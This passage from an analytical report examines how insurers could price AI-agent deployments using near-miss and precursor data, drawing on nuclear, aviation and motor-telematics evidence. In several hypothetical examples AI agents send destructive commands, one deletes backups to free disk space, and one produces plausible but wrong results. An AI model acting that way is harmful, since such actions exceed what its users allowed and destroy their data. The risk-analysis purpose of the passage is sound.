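The derivation assumed that each path to a loss passes through a single precursor of its own. In practice, a path often includes several failures, so an analyst who scores all of them will count the same danger more than once.

Suppose AI agents send 10,000 destructive commands in a year. The permission setting fails to block 1% of them, and the backup turns out to be broken 1% of the time, independently of the setting. A loss requires both failures, so the insurer should expect 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one loss. An analyst who scores each event by the NRC's method, giving safeguards that failed a probability of 1 and the others their usual 0.01, gets nearly four:

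| What happened | Events | Score per event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the permission setting failed | 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Only the backup was broken | 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both failed | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Neither failed | 9,801 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| All events | 10,000 | | 3.96 |

If a threshold removes the events in the fourth row, the estimate is still about three. The excess grows with more safeguards, because each additional safeguard roughly doubles the full total.

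Cottrell and colleagues called this problem a major source of overestimation. Their calculation counted each failure twice, once in its own event and again in the average failure rate they applied to events in which the same equipment had worked. They added that the size of the error depends on whether the failures coincided by chance. If the destructive command also deletes the backup, the first failure causes the second, and the usual 0.01 would be far too low.

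Actual accidents cause a similar problem. The NRC gives Three Mile Island a probability of 1, but Wheatley and colleagues argue that this overcounts it, because the relief valve could have closed and the same circumstances would not always lead to core damage. INPO objected in 1982 to adding actual failures to probabilities of failure. Basin and colleagues suggest treating only the first part of the accident as given and assigning probabilities to the rest.

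One way to correct the total in the table is to score events at a single point on the path. The permission setting failed 100 times, and each failure had a 0.01 chance of meeting a broken backup, which gives the correct answer of one. But this ignores what the insurer could learn from the backups that worked. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, show that the plain sum overestimates the accident rate, and propose a Bayesian method that uses successes as well as failures. They also propose a different measure of how close the industry came to disaster: the probability, in retrospect, of at least one core-damage accident in a given period.

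Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson each developed their own estimators. A 1998 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, compares them with the plain sum on American data from 1990 to 1993. The comparison could not show which came closest, because nobody knows the true frequency. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, tested several estimators in simulations, where the true frequency is known. Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy (1996), in *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*, reviewed the NRC's methods and judged the programme useful, but wanted more care in interpreting its results.

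### Errors in the other direction

Other errors make the estimate too low. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, criticise the assumption that dangerous events arrive regardless of whether the protections are working. Without that assumption, the accident rate has an extra term:

accident rate = (average rate of dangerous events) × (share of time protections are down) + covariance

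The covariance is positive if dangerous events tend to happen when the protections are down. Suppose an agent sends ten destructive commands a year and the permission setting is off 1% of the time. If the two are unrelated, 0.1 commands a year get through. But engineers may switch the setting off during large data migrations, when the agent sends such commands at a rate of 50 a year. If they do, the true figure is 0.5, five times as high. Cottrell and colleagues gave the example of one badly trained maintenance team that looks after two systems meant to back each other up.

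The sum also leaves out any event that nobody can score. In May 1980 operators at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska found that leaking coolant had corroded steel studs on a coolant pump. Cottrell and colleagues saw that this could have led to a large break in the cooling system, but they left it out of their total because they could not estimate the probability of a break. In 2002 the same kind of corrosion produced the hole at Davis-Besse.

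Such omissions were common. Sattison reports that the NRC's analysts identified 28 precursors in 1990 and set aside another 53 potentially significant events that they could not practically analyse. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models failed to capture 30% of the more significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. An AI insurer, without models as detailed, would probably set aside a larger share.

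### Repairs

Even a correct estimate describes the past. Because plants fix what went wrong, Basin and colleagues conclude that the 1982 estimate is "not predictive". Wortman and colleagues go further and doubt that a constant accident rate exists for a plant whose engineers keep finding and removing faults.

But a repair at one site may not be made at others. In April 1974, clogged strainers stopped the backup feedwater pumps at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin from delivering water. Nineteen months later, clogged strainers did the same at Kewaunee, in the same state. Both plants eventually removed the strainers. An insurer covering both plants would have been wrong to disregard the first event on the grounds that Point Beach was going to fix the problem.

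A deployer that tightens its own permissions protects only itself, whereas a developer that corrects a model can change the risk for every customer within days. After such a change, earlier precursors lose much of their value as evidence.

### Heinrich's triangle

Some safety managers use a fixed ratio instead of the scoring. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich concluded from about 50,000 workplace incidents that there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury for every major injury, which he drew as a triangle. If that ratio held everywhere, any incident would have a 1 in 330 chance of being the major one, and an insurer could use 0.003 in the formula for every event.

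*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) reports that Heinrich's original data no longer exist in any form that others can check, and cites a healthcare study that found no fixed ratio. The safety specialist Manuele (2011) calls it a myth that reducing the number of accidents reduces severe injuries equally.

The main objection is that severe accidents may have different causes from milder ones. *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents* compares 20 fatal accidents with 79 serious non-fatal ones and finds that they differed in type and in contributing factors. The sample is small and contains no near misses. *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (Krause, 2010) reports a larger study, sponsored by seven companies including ExxonMobil and Shell, which also found that serious injuries and deaths often have different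 causes from minor injuries.

*Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) points out that most countries' accident statistics form a pyramid. This is weak support for Heinrich, because a pyramid requires only that minor accidents be more common than fatal ones.

Yorio and Moore have better evidence from more than 25,000 American mines between 2000 and 2012. A mine with more minor incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. More severe incidents were generally a stronger warning, but whether the results formed a triangle depended on the definition of severity. Minor incidents can therefore help show how dangerous a workplace is, perhaps because poor management produces accidents of every kind, but no single ratio converts their count into an expected number of deaths.

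An insurer that based premiums on a raw count of near misses would also reward improvements that don't make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a firm has 100 near misses a year, of which 20 could have led to a catastrophe and 80 are agents filling in forms incorrectly. If the firm eliminates 50 of the form errors, its count halves but its chance of a catastrophe stays the same.

### From a precursor count to a premium

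The usual tool for weighing one customer's precursors against the average of similar customers is the *gamma-Poisson model*. The insurer describes how precursor rates vary between customers with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. These work like an imaginary record of a precursors in b deployment-years. If the customer then has N precursors in T deployment-years, the new estimate is

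precursor rate = (a + N) ÷ (b + T)

This is the credibility formula in another form, with a weight Z of T ÷ (b + T) on the customer's own record.

Nuclear analysts use gamma distributions to estimate how often accident-starting events occur. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) uses a distribution for losses of grid power that is equivalent to about 55 events in 1,750 reactor-years. Its distribution for a large break in the cooling system of a pressurised-water reactor is equivalent to 0.3 events in 50,800 reactor-years, so a single real break would change the estimate drastically.

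Suppose AI customers average 0.2 precursors per deployment-year and the insurer sets a = 4 and b = 20, so customers' rates typically differ from the average by about 50%. One customer runs ten deployments for a year and reports six precursors. Its own rate of 0.6 gets a weight of one third, so the new estimate is (4 + 6) ÷ (20 + 10), or 0.33, which is 67% above the average.

With a 0.005 chance of loss per precursor and a cost of $20 million, the expected catastrophe loss rises from $20,000 to $33,300 per deployment. Everyday claims add $8,000, and expenses, profit and margin take 35% of the premium, as before. The premium per deployment rises by 48%. The result depends heavily on the conditional loss probability:

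| Conditional loss probability | Premium before | Premium after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | $15,400 | $17,400 | 13% |
| 0.005 | $43,100 | $63,600 | 48% |
| 0.05 | $320,000 | $525,100 | 64% |

In each row, the catastrophe part of the premium rises by the same 67%, because the uncertain probability cancels out. The insurer still needs that probability to calculate the size of the catastrophe part. If it cannot settle on a probability, it could apply the 67% increase to its existing catastrophe charge and use precursors only to divide that charge among its customers.

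Claims would hardly have changed the price. If the insurer had applied the same model to losses, with the same relative spread between customers, a year without a loss across the ten deployments would have lowered the estimated loss rate by 0.25%.

However, the model uses the customer's reported count without correcting for underreporting. If the customer had reported only two of its six precursors, its rate would have matched the group average, and it would have saved about $205,000 a year across its ten deployments. A customer that reports none gets a third off the catastrophe part of its premium, whether or not any precursors occurred.

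## Voluntary reports: what confidential reporting in aviation shows

Nuclear operators have to report, but American aviation relies much more on people who choose to describe their own mistakes and close calls. The best-known programme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### The flight before TWA 514

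On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and had narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

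The FAA set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975, but it also punishes pilots who break the rules. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's view that this role would discourage people from trusting the programme. In August 1975 the FAA therefore agreed that NASA, which cannot punish pilots, would receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

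Anyone can file a report. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 of them, private and other general-aviation pilots filed 1,418, and flight attendants filed 1,302. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers filed between 200 and 300 per group. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976.

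### What happens to a report

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they send an alert without identifying details to an organisation that can fix the problem. They combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to analyse in full for the public database. An analyst may also call the reporter with questions.

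The analysts then remove anything that could identify the reporter or others involved, often replacing the airport's name with "ZZZ". NASA sends back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name as proof of filing and destroys the original report. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

An insurer could learn about a new hazard from such a de-identified report but could not use it to adjust a customer's premium, because nobody can trace it to a customer. The public database is also a poor basis for statistics, since analysts choose which reports go into it.

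### The protection and its limits

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to use these reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone. The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, for example from a controller. In that case it can record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
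- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the reporter in violation during the previous five years; and
- the reporter filed within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of accidents and crimes are not confidential. NASA forwards them, with names, to the FAA and either the accident investigators or the Justice Department. A report about a deliberate violation stays confidential but does not protect the reporter from a penalty. A federal court upheld one pilot's licence suspension on these grounds, even though the pilot had filed a report.

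AOPA's *Secret is safe* notes that some pilots file out of concern for safety and others to gain immunity. The immunity is worth most to a pilot who may have broken a rule and thinks somebody noticed, so the reports probably overrepresent such events. The immunity covers only the FAA's own penalties, so it would not stop an insurer from raising a premium.

### Airline programmes and automatic records

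Many airlines run Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), in which employees report to the airline under an agreement with the FAA. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts this decentralised approach with the NRC's central precursor programme. The two approaches overlap in practice, because airlines forward many of the reports to NASA. NASA plans for 126,000 ASRS reports a year, 107,100 of them forwarded by airlines, according to its *Supporting Statement*, filed with the US budget office in 2025. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report.

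Controllers have a separate programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, with its own protections. Rosenkrans (2012) writes that after it began, controllers filed far more reports than ever before.

Other systems collect data without anyone deciding to report. Under Flight Operations Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines analyse data from their aircraft's recorders. The FAA has a radar-based archive called PDARS and a system called ARIA, which automatically flags risky traffic situations. Many aircraft also carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which can issue instructions to climb or descend.

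These systems record events whether or not anyone remembers them or fears a penalty, but they cannot record why the events happened. A radar track might show an aircraft descending too early, as TWA 514 did, without showing that the crew had misread the clearance.

### What the reports have revealed

Reports can supply that explanation. NASA says they contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities at critical stages of a flight, and to the development of TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. Most results are more modest. In 2023, after an ASRS alert about taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

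A single report can justify such a change, since someone can check it by looking at the paint. NASA sent 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports received that month. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the programme has prevented, so the case for the programme rests on a list of changes that NASA itself compiled, not on a measured fall in accidents.

An insurer could likewise use narratives to find accident paths missing from its model, as the corrosion at Davis-Besse was missing from the nuclear model. For example, a deployer might report that an agent deleted backups to free disk space. This report might reveal a similar gap, even if the insurer didn't know how often such deletions happened.

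### Why the number of reports is not a rate

In its early days the ASRS received about 400 reports a month, compared with more than 10,000 now. Flying has not become 25 times as dangerous. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = events × share that somebody notices × share of those that somebody files

Suppose the number of events falls by 20% while the share that people report rises from 10% to 15%. The number of reports then rises by 20%, even though flying has become safer.

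The number of reports also depends on how much flying there is. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 but only 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air traffic. Dividing by the number of flights would correct for this, but not for changes in people's willingness to file.

Even the people who run a programme may not know why the number of reports has changed. AIN (2025) reports that submissions to a programme for charter operators fell steadily from 210 in January to 146 in June 2025. The foundation that runs it suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the earlier figures, or that safety had improved, but warned that employees might have been taking part less. AIN suggested that this last explanation might be more likely, because other programmes were still receiving many reports.

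Automatic records offer a check on the reports people file. In 1983 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, compared radar data with the official record of controllers' errors. It found several unreported cases of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allowed. Jansen (2013) described how a government inspector interpreted a rise in recorded errors after the FAA introduced a new reporting system. Automatic detections had risen by 39% over the same period, so the inspector concluded that some of the increase was real. This reasoning works as long as the automatic system has not been extended to more places.

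Automatic detection can also affect what people report. Michal Tamuz studied how computer surveillance of controllers changed the filing of near-collision reports. People have more reason to report an error in exchange for immunity when they expect a computer to have recorded it already.

### The collision near Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport, across the Potomac from Washington. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying down the river on a charted path called Route 4. They collided half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people aboard.

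A helicopter over the eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal descent to runway 33. Controllers relied on helicopter crews to see the jets and keep clear of them. That night the Black Hawk's crew twice said they had the jet in sight, but investigators concluded that the crew did not know a collision was coming.

Several systems had already recorded near misses at the airport. Homendy (2026) describes these records in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress as head of the NTSB. The table gives the monthly averages.

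| Source | What it counted near the airport | Period | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airlines | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 1.5 |
| PDARS radar archive | Airplanes and helicopters within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 5.6 |
| TCAS | Orders to climb or descend | Apr 2023–Mar 2025 | 15 |
| PDARS radar archive | The same as above, but within 1,000 feet | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 65.6 |
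| ARIA | Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 390 |

The ARIA figure matches the 15,214 close encounters that FlightGlobal reported in March 2025. Homendy said at the time that the data came from a voluntary reporting system, but the final report attributes the monthly figure to ARIA, which is automatic. Daleo reports that 85 of these encounters were extremely close. By coincidence, the first row also counts 85 pilots' reports.

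ARIA recorded 260 encounters for every pilot report, but this ratio probably overstates how many near misses went unreported, because many of the encounters probably involved crews who could see each other and kept a safe distance. Encounters within 500 feet are a fairer comparison, and the ratio there is about four to one. Some pilots also reported through other systems, so the real gap may be smaller. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) notes that no standard definition of a close encounter existed. An insurer that asks its customers for "near misses" without defining the term can expect counts that differ as much as those in the table.

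### Why nobody acted

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* puts much of the blame on the FAA. The agency placed the helicopter route too close to the approach path, did not regularly review the route or the data, and did not act on recommendations to reduce the danger.

The FAA's reviewers looked mainly for broken rules. From June 2022 to May 2025, ARIA generated 874 reports of possible risks around the airport. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. Avoiding other aircraft by sight was an approved procedure, so a reviewer checking for compliance could find nothing wrong with a dangerous encounter.

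The organisations that could have made changes often did not have the data. PSA, the airline that operated the jet, reviewed its pilots' reports and some TCAS data but had no access to PDARS or ARIA. If a helicopter without TCAS triggered an alarm on a jet, the helicopter's crew might never find out. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after the investigators told it about such alarms.

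The Army's own systems contained no reports of near midair collisions in the area, and the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. The pilots said they felt free to raise safety concerns, so protection from punishment was apparently not enough to make them report. In research Homendy cites, pilots also said they don't report because filing takes effort and they doubt a report will change anything. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

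The people who did recognise the danger could not get anyone to act. In 2013, a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet, in the same area as the later collision, prompted controllers at the airport to propose moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, but senior management did not adopt it and, members of the group recalled, never explained why. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the pilots' chart, but the FAA refused because "hotspots" were a category for ground traffic.

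Near-miss reports are therefore useless to an insurer unless somebody has the time to analyse them and the authority to respond. An underwriter can at least respond by changing the price or terms of a policy, an option the controllers did not have.

Surviving many near misses also does not show an insurer that the overall accident rate is low. The PDARS archive contains 348 encounters within 500 feet. (The monthly averages imply about five years of data, though the dates span seven, so the record seems to have gaps.) Suppose that just before the accident, an analyst had looked at about 350 such encounters, none of which had ended in a collision. By the rule of three, the chance of a collision per encounter was below 3/350, which gives an upper limit of three collisions over the period covered. With 3,500 encounters, the upper limit would still have been three, because the number of encounters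 cancels out.

To learn more, the analyst would have had to study how an encounter could turn into a collision, as the NRC does with reactors. The information needed to do this was available. Price reports that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once, and comparing the chart with the approach path showed the 75-foot gap. But nobody was using the radar data to track helicopters that flew too high.

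The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), makes 33 recommendations to the FAA, including an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of these encounters, and a process for promptly notifying everyone involved in a near miss.

### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss can make people less careful. Controllers at the airport described a "make it work" mentality. Visual separation had worked so often that they came to expect it to, and the investigators thought this expectation made it harder to notice when the method was failing.

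Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in experiments. In one, participants evaluated the manager of a space mission who had made questionable decisions. Depending on the version they read, the mission succeeded, failed or survived only through luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that could wreck it. Those who knew the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive on. They judged the risk lower, although all participants had the same information about the odds.

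A study of real airlines points to a similar conclusion, though running an airline is very different from making decisions about an imaginary rover. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined US airlines from 1990 to 2007, using a statistical model that compared each airline's accident record with its own record at other times. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after those of competitors. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear signs of serious danger. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* summarises the researchers' concern that near misses "may masquerade as success".

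An underwriter could make the same mistake with the AI agent that tried to delete a database but was blocked by a permission setting. The blocked command is some evidence that the setting works, which lowers the estimated risk. But it is also evidence that the agent sends such commands, which can easily raise the estimate by more.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that customers' agents send an average of five destructive commands per deployment-year, with the same relative spread between customers as in the earlier gamma-Poisson example. The insurer believes that the permission setting misses 1% of these commands, and gives this belief as much weight as data from 100 past commands. One customer's agent then sends 20 destructive commands in a year, and the setting blocks them all.

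| | Before | After 20 blocked commands |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive commands expected per year | 5 | 13.3 |
| Share that the setting misses | 1% | 0.83% |
| Commands expected to get through per year | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The setting's estimated miss rate improves slightly, from one in 100 to one in 120, but the expected number of commands that get through still more than doubles. An underwriter who saw only 20 blocks out of 20 might have offered this customer a discount.

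Even the small improvement depends on what stopped the commands. If the permission setting let a command through and the deletion failed only because the network happened to be down, the underwriter should count that as a failure of the setting. A useful near-miss report therefore has to state which safeguard stopped the event, or that none did.

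## Statistical studies of near-misses and insurance claims

Aviation has millions of reports but few crashes to compare them with. Motor insurers have plenty of claims, and their telematics devices count hard braking and other risky manoeuvres. Researchers can therefore test whether drivers with more near misses also have more claims.

### What a car counts as a near miss

Guillen, Nielsen and colleagues (2020), in *Can automobile insurance telematics predict the risk of near-miss events?*, followed 157 drivers in Greece. Their sensors logged an event when acceleration or braking exceeded 6 m/s². Braking at that rate would stop a car travelling at 50 km/h in 2.3 seconds. Each event's severity score, from 0 to 10, depended on how steeply the reading rose from that threshold to its peak. For dangerous turns, the score depended on how close the car came to the maximum speed at which it could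 stay on the road. Later studies also include the time drivers spend using a phone.

All of these measures are proxies for near misses. A sensor detects that a car braked hard but not whether it was about to hit anything, and using a phone on an empty road is a hazard, not a near miss. Thresholds also vary. The American insurer Progressive counts braking as hard at 7 mph per second (about 3.1 m/s²), roughly half the Greek figure. As with the close encounters near Washington, counts that use different definitions aren't comparable.

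The Greek data also suggested that different events have different causes. City driving was associated with more hard braking, speeding with more hard acceleration, and night driving with fewer dangerous turns. Guillen and colleagues therefore advise against adding the event types together. They had no claims data, so they could not test whether any of these events predicted accidents.

### 641 drivers and their past claims

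Guillen, Nielsen and Pérez-Marín (2021), in *Near-miss telematics in motor insurance*, had claims data for 641 drivers observed over 7,570 vehicle-weeks between 2016 and 2019. None of the drivers reported a claim while the telematics device was recording, although typical rates would imply about seven. The researchers therefore used earlier at-fault claims from insurance records that covered five and a half years on average.

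They fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of rare events:

expected claims = weeks insured × exp(b₀ + b₁ × engine size + a₁E₁ + a₂E₂ + …)

Each E is the number of events of one type in a week, and each additional event multiplies the expected claims by exp(a). For medium acceleration, a is 0.307 and exp(0.307) is 1.36, so each additional event raises the expected claims by 36%.

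| Event | Change in claim rate per additional weekly event |
|---|---|
| Acceleration, moderate | −8% |
| Acceleration, medium | +36% |
| Acceleration, dangerous | No significant effect |
| Braking, moderate | +3% |
| Braking, medium | −39% |
| Braking, dangerous | +10% |
| Phone use, per minute | About +2% (weak evidence) |

Guillen and colleagues suggest that some braking is a sign of good reflexes. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why medium braking would be associated with far fewer claims when both gentler and harder braking are associated with more. People who brake often at one level of severity probably brake often at the others too, and when counts rise and fall together, their effects can be hard to separate in a regression.

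The data also provide less evidence than 7,570 independent observations would, because the researchers copied each driver's claims record onto every week of that driver's data, about 12 times on average. This makes the effects look more certain than they are. When the researchers tried a correction, moderate braking and phone use were no longer statistically significant, but the other significant effects in the table remained so.

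The more important limitation for early warning is that the claims came before the near misses. The study can therefore show that drivers with worse records drive differently today, but not that near misses warn of future claims. Some drivers may also have become more careful after a crash, which would weaken the link between past claims and near misses.

### A bill that resembles a phone bill

Guillen and colleagues used this model to build a weekly price. For one driver in the sample, the base premium is €1.95 a week. Each hard brake adds €0.75, each hard acceleration €2.36 and each minute of phone use about €0.18. An alternative version starts at €6.66, takes off up to €5.65 for a week without near misses, and doubles the charges above a small allowance. Neither price includes the insurer's expenses.

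| Week | Distance | Hard brakes | Hard accelerations | Phone use | Bill with charges | Bill with discounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 km | 0 | 0 | 0 min | €1.95 | €1.01 |
| 2 | 73 km | 0 | 0 | 2 min | €2.32 | €1.37 |
| 3 | 104 km | 2 | 2 | 2 min | €8.54 | €7.59 |
| 4 | 260 km | 6 | 2 | 1 min | €11.35 | €15.66 |
| 5 | 705 km | 19 | 4 | 21 min | €29.46 | €61.60 |

A driver can see at once what a hard brake costs, but the charges don't follow the model closely. To keep the bill simple, the charge is the same at every severity, so a driver pays €0.75 even for medium braking, which was associated with 39% fewer claims. The charges are also upper limits, not expected costs. At the sample's average event counts, a driver would pay about €8 a week under the first version, while the reported claim frequency and average claim cost imply expected losses of about €2. An insurer would have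 to scale the charges down before using them.

When the paper came out, no insurer had tried the scheme, so its effect on driving was unknown.

### Last week's speeding, this week's claims

*Pricing weekly motor insurance drivers’ with behavioral and contextual telematics data* (Guillen, Pérez-Marín and Nielsen, 2024) matched weekly driving records to claims from the same period for 19,214 drivers in Spain. They drove 181 million kilometres and had 922 at-fault claims.

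The data did not include hard braking, so the researchers counted trips on which the driver broke the speed limit. Speeding is more a risky habit than a near miss, but it predicted claims. Each urban trip with speeding raised the expected number of claims in the following week by about 7%, so ten such trips would nearly double it.

Even so, the average chance of an at-fault claim in a given week was only 0.12%, so almost every driver who sped a lot still had no claim the next week. On a rough measure, adding urban speeding to age, gender and engine power raised the share of variation the model explained from 0.14% to 0.28%. That is far too little to predict who will crash next week. But an insurer needs only the average rate for a group of similar drivers, so a factor that doubles the rate is worth charging for.

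The distance driven in the previous week improved the model about as much as speeding did. Speeding remained significant when the model also included distance, so it added some information beyond distance. The sample was not typical of all motorists, because the insurer marketed this kind of policy mainly to young people and the average age was 29.

### Near misses or kilometres?

Distance is a problem for the near-miss bill too. In week 5 the driver braked or accelerated hard about 3.3 times per 100 kilometres, compared with 3.8 times in week 3. Yet the bill with charges was more than three times as high in week 5 as in week 3, mostly because the driver covered nearly seven times the distance. More driving means more risk, but an insurer could charge for distance using an odometer, without counting near-misses.

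*Driving Behavior and Insurance Pricing* (2025) analysed five years of trips by 100,000 Italian policyholders. For most types of harsh manoeuvre, drivers with more events in a year had more claims that year but fewer claims per kilometre. People who drive a lot accumulate more events and more claims, but they tend to use motorways, where accidents per kilometre are rare.

The reversal shows that a raw count of harsh-braking events can largely reflect how much a vehicle is driven. It doesn't prove that harsh braking is harmless, because the comparison used events per year and claims per kilometre, rather than measuring both per kilometre. An AI insurer has the same problem with a customer whose agents attempt many forbidden deletions, since those agents may just perform more tasks than other customers' agents.

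In the Italian data, the black boxes recorded a crash whenever they measured an acceleration above 3 g, three times that of gravity. Many of these crashes led to no claim, and some claims had no recorded crash, for example because the car was parked with the engine off.

### Warnings from driver-assistance cameras

*Predictive Modeling for Driver Insurance Premium Calculation using Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Masello, Sheehan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether richer data predicts claims better, using 354 commercial drivers in Ireland. Dashboard cameras monitored both the road and the driver, and gave warnings about tailgating, leaving a lane without signalling, an imminent collision, fatigue and distraction. The study again used past claims, in this case 62 at-fault claims over two years.

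Lane departures were associated with more claims, and there was weak evidence that distraction and serious speeding were too. Collision warnings, tailgating and harsh braking had no significant effect. Harsh acceleration was associated with fewer claims, which Masello and colleagues attribute to the skill of professional drivers.

The researchers also tested how well machine-learning models could rank drivers who were not in the training data. A random ranking puts a driver with a claim above one without a claim half the time. The best model did so 63% of the time without the camera warnings and the data on roads, traffic and weather, and 59% of the time with them, a difference too small to be meaningful. The extra data improved one model's probability estimates but did not consistently improve the others'.

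Sixty-two claims are too few to detect a weak or moderate effect. All the drivers also received regular safety coaching, which may have made them more alike. Still, an insurer cannot assume that a more sophisticated warning is a better predictor.

*Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (Zhang, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same fleet to forecast near misses instead of claims. The highest weekly count for one driver was 3,996 harsh accelerations, which looks more like a faulty device than a driving style. An insurer that bills for each event would need to catch such errors before charging for them.

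### What a sensor misses

Some dangerous driving is smooth, so it can look safer than normal driving if braking readings are simply counted. In *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency–Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment*, Lee, Badescu and Lin (2026) compared a driver's normal motorway trip with one on which the same driver acted drowsy. With a simple threshold for braking, the normal trip produced 41 readings and the drowsy trip only 31, but the seven most extreme readings all came from the drowsy trip. They therefore propose giving more weight to rarer and more extreme readings. Their data set is small, with six drivers and 40 trips, and contains no claims.

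Like the drowsy driver, an AI agent that produces plausible but wrong results may trigger few alarms before it causes a loss. Sensors that record only movement also cannot determine fault. A driver may brake hard because they were inattentive or because another driver pulled out in front of them, and only inattention is likely to lead to an at-fault claim.

These studies also provide little evidence about catastrophes. The average claim cost between €2,300 and €3,300, and the largest category in the 641-driver study had a cost of €100,000. That study multiplied the number of claims by their average cost, so it could not show whether near misses predict expensive claims.

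The Spanish researchers needed about 15,000 driver-years to collect 922 claims. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one AI catastrophe per 1,000 deployment-years, an insurer would need 922,000 deployment-years to collect as many claims.

### Automated vehicles

Self-driving and partly self-driving cars are the closest AI case. A *disengagement*, in which the automated system stops driving and a human takes over, could count as a near miss. According to Guillen and colleagues, Tesla's formula for predicting collisions counts forced disengagements of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, along with hard braking, aggressive turning, unsafe following and collision warnings. But Autopilot forces a disengagement when the driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention, so this count measures the driver's attention more than the software's reliability.

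Automation can also change how hard braking relates to claims. If an automatic system brakes hard in time to avoid a pedestrian, it adds a near miss to the record and prevents a possible injury claim. An insurer that used the old relationship would overcharge for the safer car.

Claims data show a similar shift in the ratio of injuries to minor damage. Masello and colleagues cite an analysis of 11 million vehicles by the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions. Vehicles with driver-assistance systems had injury claim costs 23% lower per vehicle than other vehicles, but collision claim costs only 8% lower. An insurer that estimated the assisted vehicles' injury costs from their collision costs, using the ratio for other vehicles, would have overestimated the injury costs by about a fifth (0.92 ÷ 0.77 is 1.19).

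The error could also go the other way, which would be the worse mistake for an AI insurer. Another study that Masello and colleagues cite estimates that automation will reduce the number of claims but increase the number of very expensive ones.

Developers also use near misses to change the system itself. Insurance Journal's *Near-Miss Data Can Expedite Self-Driving Vehicle Algorithm Training* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Michigan trained self-driving software on simulated near misses and other dangerous situations and improved its safety performance by 90%. This suggests near misses contain useful information about how such software fails.

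None of this work tests whether disengagements or minor contacts predict injury claims, so their value for pricing injury risk remains unproven. Testing this is difficult even for ordinary cars, partly because different firms hold the driving data and the accident records. Guillen and colleagues note that telematics companies usually have no accident records and that insurers are reluctant to reveal what they base their prices on.

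### Hospitals and malpractice claims

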